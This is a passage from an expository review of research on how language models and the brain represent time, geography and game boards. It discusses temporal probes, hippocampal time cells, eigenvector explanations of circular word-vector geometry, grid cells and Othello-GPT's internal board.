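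Their prompts describe three people, attach a time to each, such as a birthday, the length of a workshop or how often someone waters the plants, and end with a question whose answer is one of the three names. They mainly tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters, along with Llama models of up to 70 billion. Calendar dates formed a circle, while other kinds of time formed lines or clusters. The shapes were largely the same across models but changed with the question. For example, asking who was born in spring calls for sorting birthdays into seasons instead of ordering them.

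Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidate shapes and note that the scores are often close, so they needed statistical tests to choose between them. If a circle scores best, it is the best of those seven, but the true shape may be one they didn't test.

They also added noise to the part of the activations that contained the shape. The models' answers became worse, while equal noise in random directions had almost no effect, so the models use the information in that part. But the noise would do the same damage if the models used that information without relying on its circular arrangement. Engels and colleagues gave better evidence that the arrangement matters by moving a day to a chosen position and getting the corresponding answer.

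### Distance from the present

In the 19th century, Gustav Fechner proposed that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, a relationship psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law. He built on Ernst Weber's observation that people notice a change in weight only if it is a large enough proportion of the weight they are already holding. An extra kilogram is obvious in a two-kilogram bag but hard to notice in a thirty-kilogram suitcase.

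Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked whether language models treat years in a similar way. They had 12 models rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. As a control, they repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year".

They compared the ratings with three formulas for distance. One treats years as ordinary numbers and subtracts their logarithms. Another counts how many digits have to change to turn one year into the other. The third, which is of most interest, takes the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, then subtracts one logarithm from the other if both years are on the same side of 2025 and adds them if they are not.

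For example, 2015 and 2005 are 10 and 20 years before 2025. The natural logarithms of 10 and 20 are 2.30 and 3.00, so the two years are about 0.69 apart on a logarithmic scale. The years 1825 and 1725 are 200 and 300 years before 2025, with logarithms of 5.30 and 5.70, so they are about 0.41 apart. The distance between 2005 and 2015 is therefore larger than the distance between 1725 and 1825, although the second interval is ten times as long.

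This formula was the best fit for six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o (R² = 0.54), Llama-3.1-70B (0.58) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.63). It was also the best fit for Qwen2.5-72B, but with an R² of only 0.31. Counting digits was the best fit for two other Qwen models, and nothing fitted the two smallest Llama models.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a subjective reference point in time. The ratings suggest that recent years are more distinct for many models, but the evidence for a reference point at 2025 is weaker. For GPT-4o, the reference-point formula also fitted best in the control task, where the prompt presented the years as numbers (0.65, against 0.63 for ordinary logarithms). Perhaps the model treats 1874 as a year even when it is presented as a number. The formula also gives odd distances between years on either side of 2025. As written, it puts 2024 and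 2026 at a distance of zero, because the logarithm of one is zero, and it puts 2015 twice as far from 2035 as from 1925.

They fixed the reference year at 2025 in advance. When they looked for the years where neighbouring years seemed least alike, they found 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. These are all fairly recent, as expected if the models distinguish best between the years people have written most about.

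Li and colleagues also searched the ten open models for neurons that respond more strongly to a year than to the same digits presented as a number. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the neurons they examined qualified. In several models, the average activity of the thousand most responsive of these neurons was lowest near a particular year and rose for earlier and later years. In the best-fitting of many layers in Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variance in activity for past years. They did not change the neurons' activity to test whether the models' ratings would change too.

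The pattern may come largely from the training text. Li and colleagues compared the years' vectors in three embedding models, networks that turn a piece of text into a single vector. The formula based on 2025 fitted these about as well, with R² between 0.52 and 0.64. Future years were especially similar to one another, probably because few texts describe distinct events in them. Static vectors would have been a better control, because embedding models are also large neural networks and so testing them doesn't separate the text's contribution from the network's.

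### From tomorrow to five hundred years

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied how models represent the time until an event. They took sentences about waiting, such as one about a family eagerly awaiting the birth of a child, and varied only the ending, using ten phrases from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years". They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama, Gemma and Pythia families.

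To find a direction for time, they trained probes on a separate set of sentences to distinguish short horizons from long ones, such as saving money "this afternoon" from saving it "in five years". They then averaged the activations for each of the ten phrases and measured how far along this direction each average lay. The positions closely followed the logarithm of the number of days, with an average R² across layers of 0.905 to 0.954, depending on the model.

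Gupta and Shenk take this as showing that the models encode the size of the interval, not just the order of the phrases, but the two are hard to distinguish with their data. The ten intervals grow by roughly similar factors, so their logarithms rise in nearly equal steps and correlate with the ranks 1 to 10 at 0.995. The logarithmic fit did beat a fit to the ranks in most layers, but only by 2.6 to 4.8 points on a standard measure for comparing fits, and by their own rule, differences of up to 6 are inconclusive.

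Curves that flatten for the longest intervals fitted even better, decisively so by the same rule. Gupta and Shenk regard these curves as refinements of the logarithmic law because they have extra parameters. The results rule out positions proportional to the number of days, which would squeeze everything from tomorrow to next year into the first 0.2% of the scale, but they leave open whether the spacing is logarithmic. A better test would use unevenly spaced intervals, such as five within one week and five spread over centuries, so that positions based on order would differ from positions based on size.

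Gupta and Shenk also intervened on activations from short-horizon sentences, replacing either the whole activation or only its component along the time direction with the equivalent from a long-horizon sentence. In Gemma2-2B and Pythia-12B, replacing only the component produced a substantial part of the effect of replacing the whole activation in the early layers, and less in later layers. The other models showed no consistent trend. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the component had almost no effect at any layer, and Gupta and Shenk can't say whether this reflects the model or a fault in the experiment. All these interventions switched between short and long horizons, so they do not test the spacing of the ten intervals.

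Their most useful result is that the parts of a model where a probe reads time best mostly matter little to the model's answer. They ranked each model's attention heads, the units within a layer that each carry out attention separately, by how well a probe could read the horizon from the head's output. They also ranked the heads by how much altering each one changed the model's output. The two rankings had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.31, and the top tens hardly overlapped.

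### Time and tokens

None of these experiments involves the passage of time while the model is running. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters have a sense of time passing as they run. They showed each model 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths, said that the same chatbot had written both at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models chose the longer reply 67% to 92% of the time. When the prompt gave the number of tokens, accuracy rose to between 93% and 100%.

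In the hardest version, the prompt gave true token counts and false timestamps that showed the longer reply taking less time. The correct answer matched the timestamps. The two smallest models chose it only 13% and 16% of the time, and two ordinary models with 70 and 72 billion parameters chose it less than half the time. Two models trained to reason before answering scored 94% and 99%.

Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that language models can estimate how long a text took to write, which is a more modest result than their conclusion that models can perceive the passage of time. A person could make the same estimate from a printed transcript years later. A model also can't feel the wait between messages because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it performs no computation during that time. A user may paste in a thousand words in a second or think for an hour before typing three. Unless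 the text contains a clue such as a timestamp, the model can't distinguish the short delay from the long one.

Tokenisers often cut dates into pieces, which also affects how well models handle them. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. The questions involved adding to dates, converting time zones and ordering events. Gemma 3's tokeniser keeps the German "Oktober" whole but breaks the Hausa "Oktoba" into "O", "kt" and "oba". In both languages it splits the year into single digits.

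Bhatia and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes were better predicted by how badly a date was broken up or by how well a linear probe could read the year from the activations. Fragmentation was the better predictor for languages with little training text, and probe accuracy was better for languages with plenty. A plausible explanation is that a model first has to put the pieces of a date back together, and once it can do this reliably, its accuracy is limited by how it arranges years internally. The evidence is correlational, however, and better models may simply have both tidier representations and more correct answers.

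In the experiments on years and horizons, the prompt contains the date or interval, so a probe may be picking up the model's handling of numbers or set phrases as much as its knowledge of time. The probe results for famous names partly avoid this problem. "Cleopatra" contains no digits, so the model has to retrieve her date from what it has learned.

### Cells that mark elapsed time

Brains keep track of time while nothing is being said. After a signal such as a bell, time cells in a rat's hippocampus fire one after another, each for a limited period and in the same order each time (Howard, 2022, *Formal models of memory based on temporally-varying representations*). An experimenter can therefore tell how long ago the bell rang from which cell is firing.

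Pastalkova and colleagues reported in 2008 that hippocampal cells fired in sequence while rats ran in a wheel between trips through a maze. The rats had to remember which way to turn next, and the sequence depended on whether they were about to turn left or right. A rat in a wheel stays in one place, so a change of location could not explain why different cells fired as the seconds passed. The sequences did not appear when rats ran in the wheel without a memory task.

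MacDonald and colleagues, who introduced the term "time cells" in 2011, had rats wait about ten seconds between an object and an odour. When the wait became longer, many cells began firing at different moments, much as place cells remap in a new room. Umbach and colleagues (2020) found time cells in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Some neurons in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired at consistent moments while the patients studied or recalled lists of words.

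Time cells become less precise as time passes after the signal that starts an interval. Cells that fire later also fire for longer, and there are fewer of them per second. Cao and colleagues (2022) found that in rats, the times at which these cells peak are spaced about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about as many cells peak between one and two seconds after the signal as between four and eight.

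Other signals change more slowly. Tsao and colleagues (2018) recorded from the lateral entorhinal cortex, which has few grid cells, while rats foraged in boxes. The neurons' combined activity drifted steadily and tracked elapsed time over periods from seconds to hours. When the rats instead ran the same route repeatedly, the activity distinguished laps less well and moments within a lap better. The drift therefore seems to depend on what happens to the animal, not only on an internal clock.

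Memory theorists had long assumed something like this. In the models that Howard reviews, the brain holds a "temporal context", a summary of the recent past that changes gradually. The brain links each event to the context in which it occurs, and remembering the event brings back that context. This would help explain why one memory of a holiday tends to bring back others from the same afternoon.

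Both time cells and the year ratings of language models show compression towards the distant past, which Li and colleagues interpret as a solution that biological and artificial networks may share. The resemblance is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Time cells compress the seconds since an event the animal experienced, and each cell fires during its own part of the interval. The neurons in Qwen2.5-72B respond to a written year, and the published curve averages many of them. Nobody has shown that each neuron responds to its own range of years. Logarithmic curves also appear whenever a system represents common things more finely than rare ones, and recent years are common in text.

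A closer counterpart to time cells would be a signal in a language model that tracks how much text has passed since some event, such as the last line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku has one that counts characters. But it measures distance in text, so it would not change during a pause.

### Moving along a timeline

Mental timelines offer a better comparison for the results on years. Gauthier and van Wassenhove asked people to imagine themselves some years in the past or future and then judge whether historical events came before or after that moment. People answered more slowly from an imagined time than from the present, and they found events close to the imagined moment harder to judge than distant ones. The same happened when they imagined themselves in another part of the world and judged whether places lay to the east or west. These effects suggest that people treat dates as positions they can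 view from different points, whether or not time cells are involved.

Zhang and Rayz (2025), in *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, gave four language models a similar task. They took timelines from Wikipedia, replaced the names of people and events with placeholders, and told each model that the current time was, say, 1905. The model rated how close an event was to that moment. They moved the "now" along each timeline to get 19,448 comparisons.

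The ratings of all four models peaked at the stated present and fell on both sides, more steeply towards the future. The models largely agreed on dates within about fifty years of that present. Further away, Qwen3-30B's ratings correctly stayed near zero, while Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini sometimes rated remote events as close to the present.

The models can therefore answer from a viewpoint other than the time of their training. But the passages contained the dates, so the models could have answered by subtracting one year from another. Zhang and Rayz measured only ratings. The human results are more informative because the difficulty of a judgement changed with the imagined position, which gives some indication of how people reach it.

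Combining this task with that of Li and colleagues could show whether a model's timeline has a movable viewpoint. One would tell Qwen2.5-72B that the year is 1900 and look again at the neurons whose activity is lowest around the present. If the low point moves to 1900, the neurons represent distance from an adopted "now", and holding their activity constant should change the model's judgements about what is near and far. If the low point stays close to 2020, the neurons more likely reflect which years the training text covers best.

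## Why word statistics produce circles, lines and maps

Static word vectors predict a city's latitude or the year a person died fairly well, although they reflect only which words occur near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* by showing that if the rate at which two words occur together depends only on how far apart they are in time or space, their vectors must form circles, curves or maps. Very similar mathematics accounts for the firing patterns of grid cells, so language models and the hippocampal formation may resemble each other partly because they learn from similar statistics.

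### From counts to vectors

Karkada and colleagues took the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurs within 16 words of each other. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability of finding words i and j together. For unrelated words, Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ. They measure the departure from this with

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This score is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. For example, two words that occur together three times as often as chance have a score of 1.

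Word2vec's training approximately finds word vectors whose dot products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. These vectors come from M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplying by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M is a sum of terms, one per eigenvector, each weighted by its eigenvalue, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues reproduce most of M. A word's vector consists of its entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

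Suppose a language has only four words, the names of the seasons. Each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the opposite season. Under the formula, this means that neighbouring seasons occur together 5/3 times as often as they would by chance, and opposite seasons as often as they would by chance. The table lists the eigenvectors of the 4 × 4 matrix of these similarities.

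| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Multiplying winter's similarities (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5) by the entries of the alternating pattern and adding the results gives 1 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, so this pattern contributes nothing to the vectors. The constant pattern contributes the same amount to every season, so it doesn't distinguish them. That leaves two coordinates. Up to a common scale, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the only input was a table of similarities.

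### Slow waves first

The two useful patterns are a cosine and a sine, sampled four times a year. Twelve months also produce sines and cosines. If M depends only on the interval between two months, moving every month one place along the calendar leaves M unchanged, a property Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. Shifting an eigenvector of M must then give another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Sines and cosines meet this condition because a shifted sine is a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same wavelength.

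The way similarity falls off with distance determines how large each wave is. Slow waves usually have the largest eigenvalues because they give similar values to neighbouring months, which are also the most similar in M. Fast waves give neighbours opposite values, which cancel out, as in the alternating pattern of the seasons. In Wikipedia, the similarity between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval. The amplitude of the nth wave is then

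aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn

where the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ is the distance over which similarity fades. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first, and the third about a third as large.

The first wave arranges the months in a circle. The second bends the circle up and down twice, into a saddle shape like a Pringle. Karkada and colleagues found the circle both in word vectors computed from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. "May" was out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but it was in the correct place in Gemma's activations when the prompt began "The month of the year is".

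Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The slowest wave is low for the earliest years and high for the latest, while the next distinguishes the middle of the period from both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia contains so much text about those years that they break the symmetry. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also have similar activations, because the tokeniser splits years into digits.

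The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had no exact formula for the eigenvectors. They assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading patterns vary gradually across the country, and similar ones appeared in the word vectors, in a text embedding model and in Gemma. This is weaker evidence than the result for months, because they both chose the two constants in their similarity formula and judged the match by eye. They also left out Gemma's leading pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

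### What a probe can do with waves

A linear probe can recover a position by adding up waves. For a position x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The first sine accounts for 61% of the variance in x, the first two for 76% and the first ten for about 94%. A probe can therefore have a high R² even if no component encodes the coordinate directly.

Karkada and colleagues prove that if slower waves have larger eigenvalues, the squared error of the best probe falls as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of leading components the probe uses and D is the number of dimensions of the thing described. A calendar or timeline has one dimension, so doubling the number of components halves the squared error. A map has two, so halving the error takes four times as many components. A map needs more because its waves run in every direction, but only those running exactly east–west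 help predict longitude and only those running exactly north–south help predict latitude.

They tested the rate on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, and the error on the years used for fitting fell as predicted. The error on held-out years peaked sharply when the number of components reached the number of years used for fitting, unless they penalised large weights. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how well a probe can do and doesn't predict how well it will do on new items.

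The theory may also explain why coarse position is easier to decode than fine position. Slow waves are enough to tell Europe from South America, but telling apart two towns in France takes many fast waves, which are small and easily lost among other information. Llama 2's map has this weakness, but a map based on country labels would have it too, so the weakness doesn't show that Llama 2 represents geography as waves.

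### Removing the months from each other's company

The months can form a circle even without the statistics from lists and date ranges, where one month's name directly follows another's. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every similarity between two months in M to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computing vectors with 1,000 dimensions. With "May" left out of the analysis, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted similarities.

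The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year is thus a hidden variable that affects how often many words appear. If each seasonal word i has its own peak time tᵢ, and words otherwise occur independently, then

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on the difference between the two peak times. The translation symmetry now follows from the hidden variable and extends to every seasonal word, so the months are only a small part of the pattern. With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while deleting the similarities between months changes only 12 × 12 entries.

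Compression also helps restore the order of the months. The vectors have only 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, so they keep the patterns that many words share, and the order can be recovered from these patterns. If the vectors had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation by building vectors from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with no similarities between months. The months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were out of order.

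This result is relevant to the requirement that a cognitive map support new inferences, because a compressed table of word counts places March next to February even without a record of the two words appearing together.

Inference from indirect evidence is therefore too weak a test on its own. Such a table cannot compute which month comes five months after November, so few people would say that it understands the calendar.

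### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, October 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, for example, two chords occur near each other roughly as often as the same two chords transposed by the same interval, or turned upside down in a way that swaps major and minor. The theory then predicts that the chord vectors form two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. The vectors matched this closely, and their order was the circle of fifths from music theory.

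For stars, the relevant symmetry is rotation of the sky. The waves on a sphere are called spherical harmonics, and the three slowest are the three coordinates of a point on its surface. Five of the seven language models that Storan and colleagues examined had these harmonics in the expected order, slowest first. A weaker version appeared in word vectors from four stargazing guides. Storan and colleagues had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because they tended to mention neighboring objects in the sky together, so the result shows that text can contain the pattern, but not that most writing about stars does.

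The globe that other researchers recovered from Llama 2 might have a similar origin, if how often two place names occur together depends on the distance between them on the Earth's surface. Storan and colleagues caution that many families of words lack this symmetry, and that their proofs cover word vectors, not language model activations.

### Grid cells as eigenvectors

Neuroscientists had used the same kind of mathematics a decade earlier. Two place cells often fire together if their fields are close. In a uniform room, the correlation between their firing depends only on the distance between their fields. The matrix of these correlations therefore has translation symmetry, and its eigenvectors are waves across the floor.

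Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, simulated an animal wandering in a box covered by the fields of 625 place cells. These cells fed a single output cell through connections that strengthened when both ends were active, a rule known to find the leading eigenvector. The output cell's firing pattern repeated on a square lattice. When Dordek and colleagues allowed only positive connections, like most of those from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex, the lattice became triangular, like a grid cell's. A standard score for triangular lattices, averaged over about 1,500 simulations, rose from 0.30 to 1.07.

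A single wave makes stripes across the floor. Waves of equal length have the same eigenvalue in every direction, so without a further constraint any mixture of them is equally good. But all of these mixtures go below zero somewhere. Adding a constant can lift them above zero, but the total strength of the connections is fixed, so a larger constant leaves less for the waves. The best mixture therefore needs the smallest constant relative to its strength.

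| Mixture of equal waves | Highest value | Lowest value | Lowest value in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Two at right angles (squares) | 2 | −2 | −2.00 |
| Three at 120° (triangular lattice) | 3 | −1.5 | −1.22 |

The three waves need the smallest constant, and the points where all their crests meet form a triangular lattice. Allowing shorter waves that help fill the troughs reduces their advantage. Dordek and colleagues proved that the quantity being maximised cannot exceed 0.25 for stripes or squares, and found a triangular pattern that reaches 0.2558. The proof assumes a very large room and place fields that strongly favour one wavelength.

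Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, showed that a penalty on negative firing rates has a similar effect. It favours sets of three waves whose wave vectors add up to zero. If the waves have equal length, their directions are 120° apart. Networks trained on path integration with this penalty also developed triangular lattices.

The match with real grid cells is incomplete. Dordek and colleagues got no lattice from place cells with simple bell-shaped fields, only from input that averaged zero, for example because each field had an inhibitory ring around it. Their model produced two lattice spacings with a ratio of about 1.4, close to the measured ratio, but rats have at least five. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared two central assumptions of Sorscher and colleagues' theory with recordings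 from place cells and found that neither is likely to hold in the brain.

### Maps of where the animal will go next

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that place cells represent where the animal is likely to go as well as where it is. They based this on the successor representation, an idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards. For a current place s and another place s′, it is

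M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′)], starting from s₀ = s

This is the expected number of visits to s′ from now on, with a visit t steps away weighted by γᵗ, where γ is less than one.

Suppose a rat always runs along a track from A through B and C to D, and γ is 0.5. At A, the expected discounted visits to A, B, C and D are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A cell that represents C fires at 0.25 when the rat is at A, 0.5 at B, 1 at C and 0 at D. Its field stretches back towards A, as place fields do in rats that repeatedly run the same way along a track.

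Such a map also makes plans easy to revise. The value of a place is the sum of the rewards elsewhere, each multiplied by the expected visits to its location. Food worth 8 units at D gives A a value of 1. If the food moves to C, the value of A becomes 2, and the rat doesn't have to relearn the track.

The theory also explains why place fields change more near a new barrier than far from it, since the barrier changes which places follow one another. But it predicts larger fields near a rewarded location, whereas an experiment with rats in a ring-shaped pool found more fields there, of about the usual size.

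Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that grid cells encode the eigenvectors of this matrix, which would help the brain smooth out noisy predictions. Because walls affect where an animal can go, the eigenvectors change with the shape of the room. In simulations, they differed more between the two halves of a trapezoid than between the two halves of a square, as real grid patterns do. But without further constraints, the eigenvectors can have different spacings along the two sides of a rectangular room, unlike most grid cells. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggest that the non-negativity constraint of Dordek and colleagues could fix this.

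The successor representation is a kind of co-occurrence count. *A unified neural representation model for spatial and conceptual computations* (Haga, Oseki and Fukai, 2025) takes its logarithm and subtracts the logarithm of how often s′ occurs overall. The result is almost the same as pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure in work on word vectors. Karkada and colleagues' M closely approximates the same measure. The main difference is that Haga and colleagues count only what comes later, with weights that decrease over time, while word-vector methods usually count words on both sides.

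They compressed this measure into non-negative vectors and applied the same procedure to random walks and to text. For walks around a square room, about 28% of the vectors' components had grid-like patterns. For 124 million words of Wikipedia, many components responded to a single topic, such as games or presidents. This is the most direct link between word vectors and grid cells. It shows that one procedure could produce both kinds of representation in models, but it doesn't show that the brain uses that procedure.

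### The same shape without the same computation

The statistics of months in text and of places on a walk both depend largely on how far apart the months or places are, and several quite different learning rules extract the leading patterns in such statistics. Similar geometry in a language model and a brain is therefore weak evidence that they compute in the same way.

The theory also doesn't explain much of what each system does. A static vector for "May" mixes the month with the verb, but when the prompt supplies context, Gemma's activations for "May" move onto the circle from layer to layer. Pairwise counts don't explain why Llama 2 locates places more precisely than static vectors do. An eigenvector describes where a grid cell should fire, but not how the cell tracks a mouse's movements in the dark.

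A shape also does not show how a network uses it. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined number tokens, whose vectors contain periodic patterns in many language models. These patterns remained after every tested change to the training data, including changes that removed the links between numbers and the surrounding text. But a linear probe could cleanly read a number's remainder after division, such as whether it is odd or even, in only some of the models with these patterns.

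Llama-3.1-8B seems to answer questions about months largely by ordinary addition, rather than by moving around a circle of months. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tested it on questions such as which month comes four months after March, where March is 3 and the sum is 7. The model was always right for sums up to 12, but its accuracy over sums up to 96 was only 36.3%. Its activations represented the sum with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers and not a twelve-month cycle. Models can use such circles, however, since moving a weekday around its circle changed other models' answers.

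## The board inside a network trained on Othello moves

It is hard to tell whether a language model uses a map of France, partly because nobody can say exactly which sentences depend on one. Board games are easier to study because the rules fix both the position after every move and the legal replies. Researchers can therefore compare a network's activations with the true board. If they then change the activations, they can calculate how the network's predictions should change.

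In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For example, if Black has a disc on A1 and White has discs on B1 and C1, Black can play D1, which turns B1 and C1 black. A list of moves therefore does not directly give the colours on the board. To find the colour of the disc on B1, one has to work out which later moves flipped it.

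### Reading and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on such lists. The network, known as Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. Nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. Most of the results come from a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy, so the network can do no better than spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves.

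On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%. This result rules out memorised move sequences as the explanation, but the network may still have seen the same positions in training, because different openings can lead to the same board.

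Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time, which suggests that the probe wasn't just working out the flips itself from a record of the moves. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

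To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers chose one square and adjusted the latest token's activation in small steps until the probe's output matched the state they wanted, such as a black disc instead of a white one. Later layers partly restored the original disc, so the researchers repeated the change at every layer from the fourth onwards. If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's nine highest-ranked moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

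The experiment also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned what follows these positions from any training game. This is much better evidence than any of the interventions on geography. Moving Tokyo to Buenos Aires inside GPT-Neo did not change the model's answer, whereas editing one Othello square changes the network's predicted moves as the rules require.

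### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the same network represents the board linearly. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with 75.0% when discs were labelled black or white. Nonlinear probes reached 98.7% with the black and white labels.

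The colour of a disc depends on both its relative label and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Relative label | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | Black |
| Black | Yours | White |
| White | Mine | White |
| White | Yours | Black |

Changing one of the first two columns changes the colour, while changing both leaves it the same. This relationship is called exclusive-or, and no linear probe can compute it. Let m be 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and 0 when White is. A linear probe computes a score am + bt + c and outputs "black" if the score is positive. To get the two black rows right, a + b + c and c must both be positive, so their sum, a + b + 2c, must be positive. To get the two white rows right, b + c and a + c must both be negative, so their sum must be negative. But that sum is also a + b + 2c, which can't be both positive and negative.

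A nonlinear probe can combine the label with the turn, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one. This explanation holds only if the network does not also store the colour in a separate direction, and the poor accuracy of the linear colour probes suggests it doesn't.

The relative labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. A network that uses them can apply one set of rules on every turn instead of one for Black and another for White. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

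*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this view of the board egocentric. O'Keefe and Nadel used the example of a billiard table to show why a map should not depend on the viewer's position. Othello-GPT's board meets this standard only partly, because the squares stay fixed but the ownership of the discs depends on the player.

Because the network represents the board linearly, a square can be changed by adding one vector to the activations at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the more elaborate method of Li and colleagues. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

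Static word vectors showed how well a probe for cities can do without any computation by the network, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) provides a similar baseline for Othello. The baseline uses a record of who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. It classified squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on Othello-GPT. So the linear colour probes show nothing about the board beyond what the list of moves provides.

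For "mine" and "yours", however, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. That gap consists entirely of flips, so the network must somehow compute the flips.

### Seven models, one board?

Few researchers now dispute that one can read and edit a board inside Othello-GPT. The disagreement is over whether that board amounts to a model of the game or to a collection of heuristics that happens to produce the right squares.

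Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that networks trained on Othello moves learn a model of the game, and that this does not depend on the particular network. They trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. After training on the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Asking for two moves at once raised the error rate to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models slower to learn the game.

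Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, so they compared the models with one another. They looked for a linear mapping that would make one model's activations resemble another's, without telling the algorithm which activations belonged to the same position. The average similarity after alignment was between 72.6% and 97.2%, depending on the models and the games. They regard this as more direct evidence for a world model than the earlier probing results.

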